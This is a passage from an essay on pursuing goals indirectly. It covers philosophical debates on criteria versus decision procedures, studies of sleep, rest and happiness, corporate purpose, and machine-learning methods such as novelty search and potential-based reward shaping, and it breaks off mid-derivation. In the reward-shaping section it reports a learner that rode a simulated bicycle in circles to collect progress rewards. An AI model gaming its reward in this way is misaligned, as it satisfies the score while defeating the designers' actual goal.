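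Kate judges her life by her happiness but doesn't use happiness to decide when to stop writing. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction for act-utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one would produce the most happiness. He argued that act-utilitarianism is an account of what makes acts right, and that someone can accept it without using it to make decisions. He was replying to critics who complained that nobody has time to work out the consequences of everything they do. Philosophers now call the standard for judging acts a *criterion* and the method for choosing them a *decision procedure*. For the student, the exam score is the criterion, and "half study, half sleep" is a decision procedure.

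Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) gives several reasons why deliberately aiming at a goal might not be the best way to achieve it. In an emergency there may be no time to think. A timid employee may know that if he stops to consider whether to ask for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A man who spends a party wondering how to behave naturally will behave awkwardly. Always having to deliberate in the best way would also lead to a regress, because one would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend deciding that, and so on. People escape the regress through habits, such as spending more time choosing a house than choosing which shoe to lace first, without calculating how much more.

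R. M. Hare developed a similar view in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which describes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best, all things considered. Hare imagines an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias in his own favour, who could think critically all the time. Humans are short of information and time and good at making excuses for themselves, so they do better to follow principles most of the time. They use critical thinking to choose the principles and to settle conflicts between them.

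A criterion does not settle which decision procedure to use, since that depends on what happens when people use the procedure. Railton points out that someone who recommended careful calculation whatever its results would contradict the view that results are what matter. So would someone who recommended never calculating.

### Railton's condition

If Kate doesn't aim at happiness when she writes, in what sense is happiness still her goal? Railton answers a version of this question for *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the available act with the best outcome. He begins with a husband called John, who is very attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him for this, John gives an explanation that Anne might reasonably find chilling: people should help each other when they are in a good position to, and he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does.

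Juan is just as attentive to his wife, Linda. When a friend remarks on it, he says he loves her. The friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out. He has thought about whether his life does good, but doing good is not usually why he does things for Linda.

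Railton calls someone like Juan a *sophisticated consequentialist*. Such a person is committed to leading whichever life open to him has the best outcome, but not to any particular way of making decisions. He does not usually act simply in order to do what is right, but it must be true that he would try to lead a different sort of life if he did not think his own was morally defensible.

This resembles the test that came out best in the previous section, whether a method would change if it stopped serving the goal. Railton's wording is looser, since it applies to Juan's way of life and not to each thing he does. It is also more realistic, because it depends on what Juan thinks. If his marriage were doing harm that he had no way of noticing, he would carry on, and he could still be a sincere consequentialist. Railton accepts that nobody can be sure of responding correctly to every change,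 and asks only that people try.

The difference between a life and an act matters in Railton's hardest case. Juan and Linda work in different places and see each other every other week. One week she seems low, and he decides to make an extra trip. He knows that giving the fare to Oxfam would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would be better, even counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. He goes anyway. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly. But to give the money instead, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and Railton suggests that a less devoted Juan might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. So Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing.

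Railton shows that this is possible, but he offers no evidence that it is common. He grants that Juan could have sent the money this once and been just as loving afterwards. The defence depends on the claim that any character open to Juan that would have led him to send the money would do less good over his life. The defence is easy to abuse, since almost anyone can describe a selfish act as an unavoidable result of having a character that is good on the whole.

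In Railton's other example, which is easier to check, a tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to concentrate on the game itself, and over time he comes to love it and plays better. He would have dropped this approach if his play had not improved. He has learned to recognise "all I care about is winning" as the sort of thought that makes him lose, but he doesn't have to hide his wish to win from himself.

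### Wanting something and being unable to try for it

The tennis player needed time to come to love tennis and could not have decided to love it at the start of a match. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster describes states that are "essentially by-products", which people can get only as a side effect of doing something for another reason. Falling asleep is one example. When the student tries to fall asleep, she has to check whether it is working, and the checking keeps her awake. Being spontaneous and forgetting an embarrassing evening are similar.

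Taken literally, the definition is too strong for sleep. The student cannot fall asleep by an effort of will, but she can get to sleep on purpose by putting her notes in another room, reading a dull novel and turning off the light, or by taking a pill. Elster recognises that such indirect methods exist. So a by-product can still be part of a plan, provided the plan consists of things she can do at will and she can then stop thinking about it.

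Some states, unlike sleep, last only if the person forgets how he brought them about. Parfit imagines a man with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to make him believe that he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit, or he would lose the belief. The student can remember why she turned off the light, as long as she isn't dwelling on it as she drifts off. The tennis player never has to forget his coach's advice. Juan is like the tennis player, because his love for Linda survives his knowledge that such love does good, so he doesn't need to deceive himself.

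Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an aim that is hard to achieve even with good planning. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your bank account by the morning. You keep it whether or not you drink the toxin. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis, or signing a contract that would ruin you if you failed to drink.

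Most people would suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon, whether you have the money will already be settled, so you will have good reason not to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that the benefits of having an intention are not enough to produce it, and that you also need a reason to do what you intend.

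Parfit has a similar case that doesn't involve anyone eccentric. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He offers a passing driver a large reward to take him home, where the money is. The man is a hopeless liar, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. He knows that he won't pay once he is home, because paying will then be worse for him, and the driver can tell. The driver refuses, and the man spends the night in the desert. He would have been better off as a man who keeps his promises, but he cannot become one that quickly.

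The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Kavka's conclusion. He argued that it can be rational to adopt a plan because one will do better with the whole plan than without it, and then to carry it out, including the part that leaves one worse off. Someone who thinks this way could intend to drink the toxin, and would drink it. Parfit gives a counterexample to the general idea. Two people live on an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave becomes someone who ignores all threats, and his master, who always carries out his threats, knows it. This change is sensible because it will almost certainly free him. Then the master absent-mindedly repeats the threat over a coconut. The slave ignores it, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it in this case. That seems right about the coconut, since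 the man dies for nothing. It is less obvious about the driver's reward, where someone who kept his promise would have spent the night at home.

Most useful aims are easier to acquire than the intention to drink the toxin, because the activity itself can supply reasons for them. A tennis player who attends to the game finds things in it to enjoy. Sidgwick says of interests in general that we usually cannot produce a desire at will, but commonly begin to care about something if we put effort into it. Mill's experience suggests that effort is not always enough. He had worked for the good of mankind for years and was convinced that sympathy with other people was among the surest sources of happiness, but neither the work nor the conviction gave him that feeling. After he recovered, he deliberately turned to poetry and music to cultivate his feelings. Wordsworth helped him a good deal, though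 Byron, whom he had read at his lowest, had made him feel worse.

### Divided motives

Michael Stocker complained in 1976 that modern moral theories leave people with a kind of schizophrenia, because their motives cannot match the reasons the theories give. In his best-known example, you are recovering in hospital and are touched when Smith visits, until you learn that he came because he thought it was his duty. Bernard Williams made a related point about a man who can save either his wife or another person, but not both. Williams says the man has "one thought too many" if he reflects that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife.

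*The Alienation Objection*, an online introduction to this debate, describes two replies. Railton's allows people to have motives other than the general good. The other, the "subsumption strategy", holds that caring about the general good simply consists in caring about Linda, the villagers and everyone else, each for their own sake, so Juan can be moved directly by Linda's needs. This answers the complaint that he is using her as a means to something more abstract. But it does not explain why he should care more about Linda, his wife, than about a villager, and she may mind being treated as just one of eight billion people as much as she would mind being used as a means.

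Railton's reply does better with Stocker's hospital visit. Smith could come because he likes you and still be someone who would reconsider if visiting his friends were doing harm. He need not think about duty on the way to the hospital. Railton concedes that Juan's willingness to question his marriage involves some alienation from Linda, but he adds that people sometimes need that distance, and that overprotective husbands, for example, need a little more of it.

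Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the reply fails because it misidentifies the problem. They think that whether a relationship is a friendship depends partly on the conditions that govern it, including those under which one would end it. If Juan would leave Linda as soon as their marriage stopped being best for the world, he has something less than a marriage, however warmly he feels about her.

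Railton had anticipated part of this. He writes that being committed to someone for her own sake means that she gives you reasons that don't depend on other concerns. Those reasons don't have to win every time. If they did, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, because one would have to give way when their claims conflicted. This shows that a real commitment can be conditional, but not that it can be conditional on just anything, and Railton himself says that it probably matters what the condition is. A man who would leave his wife if she turned out to be a murderer may still love her a great deal, but he does not love her much if he would leave her for a slightly richer woman.

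Cocking and Oakley's objection therefore works well against a consequentialist who reviews his marriage every week and would leave for a small gain to the world. It works less well against Juan, who takes the train even when he knows the fare would do more good elsewhere. But Juan is protected from the objection because he responds so little to the general good in particular cases, and he would be less convincing as a husband if he acted on it more reliably.

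A consequentialist could accept all this and treat friendship as one of the things that make outcomes good, as Railton does. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, describe a problem that would remain. They call a theory alienating if accepting it inhibits people from taking part properly in an ideal such as friendship or community. Many such ideals involve behaviour that is not consequentialist. If it seems that friends ought to behave in these ways, consequentialists have to explain why they ought to, explain the appearance away, or admit that their criterion is wrong. Managing his own psychology well can make Juan a better friend, but it does not show that the good of the world decides how friends should act.

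### A criterion that nobody uses

Williams also suggested that consequentialism is in grave trouble if it has to "usher itself from the scene" as a way of making decisions. If people should hardly ever think about the best outcome, it is unclear what purpose it serves as the criterion of right action.

A criterion can affect what people do even when nobody is thinking about it, as long as somebody sometimes looks at the results. The student who follows "half study, half sleep" doesn't use the scoring formula during the night, but her score still determines whether the rule was a good one, and she can use that score to choose a rule for next time.

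Railton considers a more extreme case. An all-knowing demon punishes humanity to the extent that people do not follow Kant's moral theory, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton denies that this would refute consequentialism, because a theory can be true even when it is a bad idea to believe it. Some philosophers reply that a moral theory must be one that people could teach openly without violating it. Railton answers that this begs the question, because it exempts the teaching of moral theories from assessment by its consequences.

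Railton seems right that consequentialism could be true in the demon's world, but nobody there would be living by it. The converts' grandchildren would remain Kantians even if the demon died, because nobody would remember that he was the reason for the conversion. The conversion was an indirect way of pursuing the best outcome and met Railton's condition at the time, but the lives that followed do not meet it.

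A milder version could happen to anyone. Railton thinks the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for the sake of something else. If so, a hedonist has reason to become one of them, which would mean no longer being a hedonist. He may be happier than before, but if his new values later make him miserable, he won't consider that a sufficient reason to change them.

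### When to start calculating again

People who keep their criterion still have to decide when to consult it. Juan becomes like John if he asks himself every evening whether his marriage is good for the world, but he fails Railton's condition if he never asks. He can't decide when to ask by calculating whether this is a good time to calculate, because he would already be doing the calculation he was trying to avoid.

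People often separate the two in time. The tennis player thinks about the ball during a match and about his results afterwards. Sidgwick calls this an "alternating rhythm", and Hare's critical thinking is likewise best done at leisure, not in the middle of a temptation. Other people can also help. Juan's friend asks about the needier people, and a coach can watch the results while the player watches the ball.

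Having time to reflect doesn't remove bias. Parfit notes that if we want someone dead, we easily believe that the death would be for the best, so it is better to be strongly disposed not to kill even when killing seems to make the outcome better. The same applies to promises. Suppose a man would like to break 100 promises, but breaking them would be for the best in only one case. He recognises that case, but wishful thinking also persuades him in five of the others. If he trusts his judgement, he breaks all six. Unless the justified breach does more than five times as much good as each mistaken one does harm, he would do better never to reconsider his promises.

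He can reconsider only when a great deal seems to be at stake, rather than always or never. Parfit recommends this for the disposition not to kill, which should give way only if killing seems to make the outcome very much better. A high threshold rules out most cases in which a person is talking himself into something, but he also misses some small improvements that he would have been right about.

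Even a well-chosen threshold is of little use to someone who cannot act on it. Parfit's Clare can save either her child or several strangers, and she saves her child because she loves him. She already believes that the strangers' deaths are a much worse outcome, so she doesn't need to be reminded to calculate. It might be better if parents stopped loving their children whenever more lives were at stake, but people cannot control their love that precisely. If Clare had tried to stop loving her child when she learned of the danger, the strangers would have died before she succeeded.

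## Do people do better when they rest, or aim at something else?

Mill drew on his own experience of one bad winter, and the example of the student's night uses a formula with invented numbers. Researchers have since tested similar claims on real people, and the evidence is better for sleep than for happiness or profit.

### Sleep

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe an experiment in which 34 healthy young adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. They were randomly assigned to spend four hours (13 people), six hours (13 people) or eight hours (a control group of eight) in bed each night for 14 nights. Every two hours during the day they took a ten-minute reaction-time test, and the researchers counted any response that took half a second or longer as a lapse.

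Lapses stayed rare in the control group but increased throughout the fortnight in the other two. By the end, the people with four hours in bed were doing almost as badly as a separate group who had gone three nights without sleep. They were largely unaware of this. They rated themselves sleepier after the first short nights, but their ratings barely changed after that and didn't reliably distinguish the people getting four hours from those getting six. A student who cuts her sleep for weeks to study more can count the extra pages but may not notice that her attention is getting worse.

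Her test results could mislead her too. The participants also did quick sums, and the control group got steadily better at them with practice. The four-hour group hardly improved but didn't get worse. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that without the control group, one could have concluded that short sleep did no harm.

The groups were small, and reacting quickly to a signal isn't much like sitting an exam. *A systematic and meta-analytic review of the impact of sleep restriction* (Crowley, Alderman and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the student's case. It combines 39 reports on memory, with 1,234 participants. People who slept for 3 to 6.5 hours remembered less than people who slept normally, by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44). This is a small effect, which means the average well-rested person would do better than about 61% of the people who slept too little.

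The student is deciding about only one night. In *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function*, Wüst, Capdevila and colleagues (2024) combined 44 studies in which people had two to six hours for sleep on a single night. The next day, people had slower reactions and more lapses, each by about half a standard deviation. The analysis found no significant effect on working memory, choosing between responses, or holding back a wrong one. However, the researchers warned that it lacked statistical power, according to the medical news site AJMC (2024), so it doesn't show that these abilities are unaffected by a short night.

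Sleeping right up to the exam also has a drawback. In another experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, people stayed awake for 88 hours except for a two-hour nap every twelve hours. The naps greatly reduced lapses, but the participants performed badly just after waking, especially at night.

### The case against sleeping more

In *Theses on Sleep* (2022), the writer Alexey Guzey argues that sleeping an hour or two less than usual does no lasting harm, and that sleeping an hour and a half less each night gives about a month of extra waking time a year. He also reports sleeping four hours a night for about two weeks and finding no change in his cognitive ability. This is weak evidence because he is only one person and practice may have hidden a decline.

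Guzey's more serious complaint is that most sleep experiments are small and few researchers publish their plan of analysis beforehand, which leaves them free to emphasise whichever results look best. He found only one experiment on prolonged sleep loss and cognition with such a plan, and he says more sleep didn't improve any of its main outcomes.

That experiment is Bessone, Rao and colleagues' *The Economic Consequences of Increasing Sleep Among the Urban Poor* (2021). They gave data-entry workers in Chennai, India, advice, encouragement and equipment for sleeping better at home, and the workers slept 27 minutes longer a night. The extra sleep had no detectable effect on their cognition or productivity. Short afternoon naps at work improved both, though the workers also spent less time working. Guzey objects that the published paper leaves out the correction for testing many outcomes, which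 its plan had promised, so the result for naps is less secure than it looks. The result for night sleep may not apply to people who sleep more soundly. These workers' sleep was so interrupted that they slept for only five and a half of the eight hours they spent in bed, and an extra half-hour of such sleep may do less than the same amount of good sleep.

Guzey suggested that losing sleep now and then might be good for people in the way that exercise and fasting are, since these are also stressful at the time. In *Counter-theses on Sleep*, Natália Mendonça replied that the same argument could defend stubbing one's toe. She also cited a meta-analysis of 1,688 people in which short sleep lowered cognitive performance by 0.38 standard deviations. A commenter then found that the meta-analysis had recorded its largest study as one night of short sleep when the participants had had five, and that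 it had too little evidence to detect an effect on intelligence.

Many experiments have found that short sleep impairs attention, as Mendonça says. In notes added in 2024 and 2026, Guzey says that he now sleeps seven to eight hours most nights and advises against using his essay as a reason to sleep less, though he still thinks the research is poor. But he had a point about the value of time awake. Laboratory studies of memory generally give everyone the same material to learn, so they measure how sleep affects what people remember from a fixed amount of study. A student who sleeps an hour longer has an hour less to study. The Chennai experiment is unusual because it also counted the working time lost to sleep.

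### Breaks and problems set aside

*"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes. People had more energy and were less tired after a break, each by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Their performance rose by 0.16 standard deviations across 15 samples, which could easily be chance. Performance improved reliably only on tasks that were not mentally demanding. Longer breaks helped performance more, so ten minutes may be too short to recover from hard work.

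Someone stuck on a problem may do better to leave it and come back, which psychologists call *incubation*. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, combined 117 studies and found an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. The gain was larger when people had to think of many ideas, such as uses for a brick, than when they had to find the one answer to a puzzle. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break, and smaller when they spent the break on something difficult. For word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest.

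A student who is stuck on an essay question might benefit from washing the dishes, but going straight on to a hard problem in another subject would probably help her less. In the usual experiment, both groups spend the same time on the problem, and one of them also gets a break. In an exam, the break would come out of the time for answering.

### Trying to be happy

In *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003), Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein tested the paradox of hedonism by playing people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. Listeners told to make themselves as happy as possible ended up in a worse mood than those who just listened, and so did listeners who had to keep track of how happy they were.

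*Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work* (Ferguson and Sheldon, 2013) repeated the idea of having people try to feel happier while listening to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, but also used cheerful music by Aaron Copland. People who tried to feel happier while listening to Copland ended up in a better mood than people who listened to it without trying. Trying didn't help those who listened to Stravinsky. Perhaps trying to be happy works when there is something to be happy about, and otherwise mainly draws people's attention to their failure to feel happier.

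But people can also be disappointed by pleasant things. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011), Mauss, Tamir and colleagues had 69 women read a newspaper article. Half of them read one that praised the benefits of happiness. The women then watched a happy or a sad film clip. Those who had read about happiness enjoyed the happy clip less, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The article made no difference to how they felt about the sad clip, which nobody would expect to make them happy. In a separate survey of 59 women, those who valued happiness more were less happy, but only among women whose lives had been fairly free of stress.

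The questionnaire in that survey mixed wanting to be happy with worrying about whether one is. Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, separated the two in three studies with 1,815 participants. People who worried about their happiness tended to have lower well-being, partly because they tended to feel bad about their own feelings during pleasant events. Seeing happiness as an important goal was not linked to lower well-being. Luhmann, Necka and colleagues had already found in 2016 that different parts of the questionnaire were related to well-being in different ways, so the distinction doesn't depend on one team's data. But these studies measured attitudes people already had, so unhappiness may have led people to worry about happiness.

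The results fit Sidgwick better than Mill. Sidgwick's player could want fun when deciding to play, provided he forgot about it during the game. Catalino, Algoe and Fredrickson (2014), in *Prioritizing Positivity*, found in a survey of 233 adults that people who arranged their days to include things they enjoyed tended to be happier. Such people are aiming at happiness, but they do it while planning the week and don't have to check on it during dinner. (It could also be that happy people find it easier to organise enjoyable things.)

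### Companies that don't aim at profit

Kay argues that the most profitable companies are not the ones most devoted to profit. One of his examples is ICI, once Britain's largest chemical company. In the 1980s it described its aim as the responsible application of chemistry, and in the 1990s as maximising shareholder value. Its share price peaked in 1997 and then fell for years, until a Dutch rival bought what was left. Another example is Boeing, which overtook its competitors under managers who loved aircraft. Kay says it did less well after it began to talk about shareholder value.

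ICI may have changed its stated aim in response to its decline. Investors already thought the company was performing badly when the corporate raider Lord Hanson bought a stake in 1991, and the change of aim came afterwards. ICI also split off its successful drugs business in 1993, so the ICI that declined was not the same company as the one that had cared about chemistry.

Whether Boeing supports Kay's argument depends on the year. Its shares rose about tenfold between 2004, when Kay first published the argument, and early 2019. Regulators then grounded its 737 MAX after two crashes, and Kay's warning looked more convincing than it had for years.

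A collection of companies that loved their product and prospered also leaves out the ones that loved their product and failed. Rolls-Royce was deeply devoted to engineering, and it went bankrupt in 1971 developing a new jet engine.

Kay drew on a more systematic comparison, *Built to Last* (1994). Collins and Porras asked chief executives which companies were visionary, chose 18, and compared each with a less admired competitor. The visionary companies talked more about purposes beyond profit, and a dollar invested in them in 1926 would have grown to $6,356 by 1990, against $955 for the competitors. But chief executives tend to admire companies that have already done well, so the method would have favoured successful companies whatever the reason for their success. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the gap between the two groups almost disappeared after the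 study ended, as one would expect if much of it had been luck.

It is better to measure purpose first and profit later. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019), in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, used about half a million survey responses from employees of American companies. A strong sense of purpose among employees did not by itself predict how well a company would do. Companies did perform better later when employees reported both a strong sense of purpose and clear direction and expectations from management. That favours a modest version of Kay's claim, although good managers might produce both the clarity and the profits.

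In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) dealt with that problem by studying shareholder votes on whether to tie executives' pay to long-term results. When a proposal passes or fails by a few votes, the companies on either side are probably much alike, so the outcome is close to random. Companies where it narrowly passed later invested more in innovation and in relations with employees and others, and they became more valuable. These investments were an indirect route to profit, but executives made them after shareholders had given them a stronger reason to care about future profit.

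### Changing only the aim

Most of the sleep and rest experiments change what people do. The participants who had four hours in bed would have had the same lapses whether they hoped to do well on the test or only wanted the money. To test whether an aim matters, researchers have to give people the same task and change only the aim, as Mauss and colleagues tried to do with their newspaper article.

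In *The Effect of Learning Versus Outcome Goals on a Simple Versus a Complex Task*, Winters and Latham (1996) asked students to put together class schedules. They gave some students a target number of schedules, gave others a target number of good methods to find, and told the rest to do their best. On an easy version of the task, a high target for schedules improved performance. On a complicated version, students with that target did worse than those told to do their best, and students looking for methods did better than both other groups.

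People did better aiming directly at the goal when they already knew how to do the task, and aiming indirectly when they still had to learn. But the students who were looking for methods knew that the methods were for making schedules. The instructions changed what they concentrated on, but probably not what they thought the task was for.

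## Why can a machine reach a goal better by searching or training for something else?

The students who made class schedules knew what the schedules were for, whatever target the researchers gave them, but a program has only the score its designers give it. The designers can therefore score it on something else entirely and count how often it still reaches the goal. Sometimes it reaches the goal more often this way than when they score it on the goal itself.

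Potential-based shaping and calibrated surrogate losses both replace the original goal with a substitute, and both come with a proof that, under precise conditions, whatever does best on the substitute also does best on the original goal. Novelty search, rewards designed for a limited learner, and reward models chosen because learners improve quickly with them have no comparable guarantee, but they have worked in cases that researchers tried.

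### Searching a maze without looking for the exit

The usual way to improve a program by trial and error is to score each attempt by how close it comes to the goal and base the next attempts on the best ones. This fails when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips your fingers when you pull them apart. To get out, you have to push them together first.

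In one test, Lehman and Stanley used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest wall and four that worked as a compass towards the exit. A small neural network turned the readings into steering and speed. A program bred these networks by testing a population of them, copying the ones with the highest scores, making small random changes to the copies, and testing those.

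In the conventional version, a network scores higher the shorter the straight-line distance between its robot and the exit when time runs out. But the mazes have dead ends that stop just short of the exit. A robot stuck in one scores well, and so do its descendants, which get stuck there too. To get out, they would first have to move further from the exit, and the program discards networks that do that.

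*Novelty search* keeps the robot, the maze and the breeding program, and changes only the score:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and note where it ends up.
2. Find the k nearest end points, counting those of the other robots and those in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where x is the robot's own end point and μ₁ to μₖ are its neighbours.
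4. If the score is above a threshold, add x to the archive.
5. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, and repeat until one reaches the exit.

With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its two nearest neighbours scores the average, 2, and one that stops 20 and 24 units away scores 22. The position of the exit doesn't affect the score. The first robots stand still, run into corners or go round in circles, and these places soon stop being new. After that, a robot can score well only by getting somewhere no robot has been. Many different networks take the robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer places to explore than networks.

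Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, "Straight Toward Objective" Loses!*, quotes the result from Lehman and Stanley's later book. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, while scoring by distance solved it in 3. Lehman and Stanley also bred controllers for a two-legged robot, which walked further with controllers bred for novelty than with those bred for walking distance. All the early robots fall over, so breeding for distance favours the ones that fall furthest, and these are poor starting points for learning to walk.

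Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, repeated the maze test with 100 runs on each of four mazes. Scoring by distance failed 29 times on the easiest maze and every time on the two hardest. Novelty search solved the three harder mazes 93, 85 and 48 times. Breeding from robots picked at random never solved either of the two hardest, so trying many things doesn't by itself explain novelty search's success. A variant that rewarded robots for ending up far from where recent trends predicted solved the three harder mazes 99, 99 and 67 times.

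People had designed these four mazes to mislead a robot that heads for the exit. Gravina and colleagues also had a computer generate 60 mazes and ran each method 50 times per maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than scoring by distance on 40% of the generated mazes, less often on 15%, and equally often on the rest. It needed about 10% fewer trials on average. This advantage is much smaller than 39 to 3.

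### How much of the goal remains

Novelty search depends on the goal more than the title *Abandoning Objectives* suggests. Lehman and Stanley say that someone has to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop. Without this check, the program would keep looking for newer places even after a robot had reached the exit.

The goal also affects what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they ended up, which makes sense if the goal is to reach a particular place. If they had compared robots by how many times they turned, the program would have bred robots that made widely different numbers of turns, perhaps without any of them leaving the first corridor. They recommend novelty search for problems where there is an intuitive way to describe behaviour and the surroundings limit what a robot can do. The limits matter because a robot that could leave the maze would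 find endless new places outside.

Moreover, the losing method scored robots by a proxy for the goal of reaching the exit. It used straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better guide, but measuring it requires already knowing the way out. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, accept that a score could reward the right intermediate steps, but point out that people usually don't know what those steps are. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less a measure of closeness to it helps.

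The maze experiments compare two proxies, and the one that looks less like the goal worked better. They also show that researchers can use a goal to decide when a search has succeeded without using it to guide the search, which matches the distinction philosophers draw between a criterion and a decision procedure. The researchers were pursuing the exit indirectly, through a program that wasn't pursuing it.

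Novelty search is not guaranteed to reach the goal. Woolley and Stanley note that it tends to get lost when there are very many ways to behave. To fix this, they had a person look at the robots' behaviour on a screen and pick the promising ones, while novelty search supplied more to choose from. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. It also meant that progress towards the goal guided the search again, now judged by a person who could recognise it where a simple distance score had failed.

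### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed a visitor 15 images and produced variations on the ones the visitor picked as appealing. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull in 74 generations, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six of these pictures and set each as a target for the same breeding program. A computer now chose the parents by how closely they resembled the target. The population was ten times as large as on the website, and each of the 20 runs per picture could last up to 30,000 generations.

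| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reproduced it, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Poor picture comparison does not seem to explain the computer's failures. When Woolley and Stanley gave it the right network for the simple pattern and had it adjust only the five connection strengths, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They argue that a better comparison would have made the results worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter comparison would have rejected them sooner.

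The successful runs also produced more complicated networks, with about 20 functions compared with 7 in the original crescent. Selecting for resemblance rewards every patch that makes the picture a bit more like the target, so the program adds patches instead of finding the simple rule behind the whole shape. The extra complexity may not matter to someone who only wants a crescent, but it makes the network a worse starting point for breeding anything else.

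The experiment is weaker evidence against pursuing a goal directly than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after visitors had found them. Nobody had asked the visitors for a skull, and they would probably have failed too if someone had. Woolley and Stanley call breeding the skull again from scratch virtually impossible even for a person, and mention that people who came to the site with a particular picture in mind often found it frustrating. The experiment therefore compares the chance of reaching one named picture with the chance of reaching any picture that someone likes. It gives good evidence that resemblance to the target is a bad guide to the early steps, but much weaker evidence that a person who needs a picture of a skull should stop looking for one.

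Woolley and Stanley suggest judging such a program by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can produce the same thing twice. That is reasonable, but it changes the original goal. If the goal is many appealing pictures, picking appealing pictures is a fairly direct way to pursue it.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A robot can also fail because it gets too little feedback, even if none of it is misleading. Suppose a robot trained by reinforcement learning gets a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and nothing for anything else. If it has to choose correctly at 20 two-way forks in a row, choosing at random will get it out about once in a million tries, and until it gets out it has no reward to learn from.

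Language models have a similar problem when they are rewarded only for the right final answer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics (2026)* proves, for a simplified model, that once a task needs more than a critical number of steps, the learning signal shrinks exponentially with the task's length. The signal shrinks even when the model happens to answer correctly, because one right answer gives hardly any information about which of the many possible routes was good.

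A natural remedy is to add small rewards for progress, which researchers call *shaping*. This can easily go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, because it earned a reward during the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

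The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might stand for how promising it looks. For moving from s to a new situation s′, the program gets an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is again the discount on later rewards. The potential works like height on a hill, in that the program loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up.

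Take a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with the exit at square 3. Leaving earns 1, and γ is 0.9. Let the potential be minus the number of steps left, so Φ is −3, −2, −1 and 0. A program that walks straight to the exit gets extra rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. With the discount, they come to

1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3

Now suppose that it takes a step forward, a step back, and then walks to the exit. Its extra rewards are 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and with the discount these also come to 3. The reason is that nearly everything cancels. For a route of three steps, the sum is

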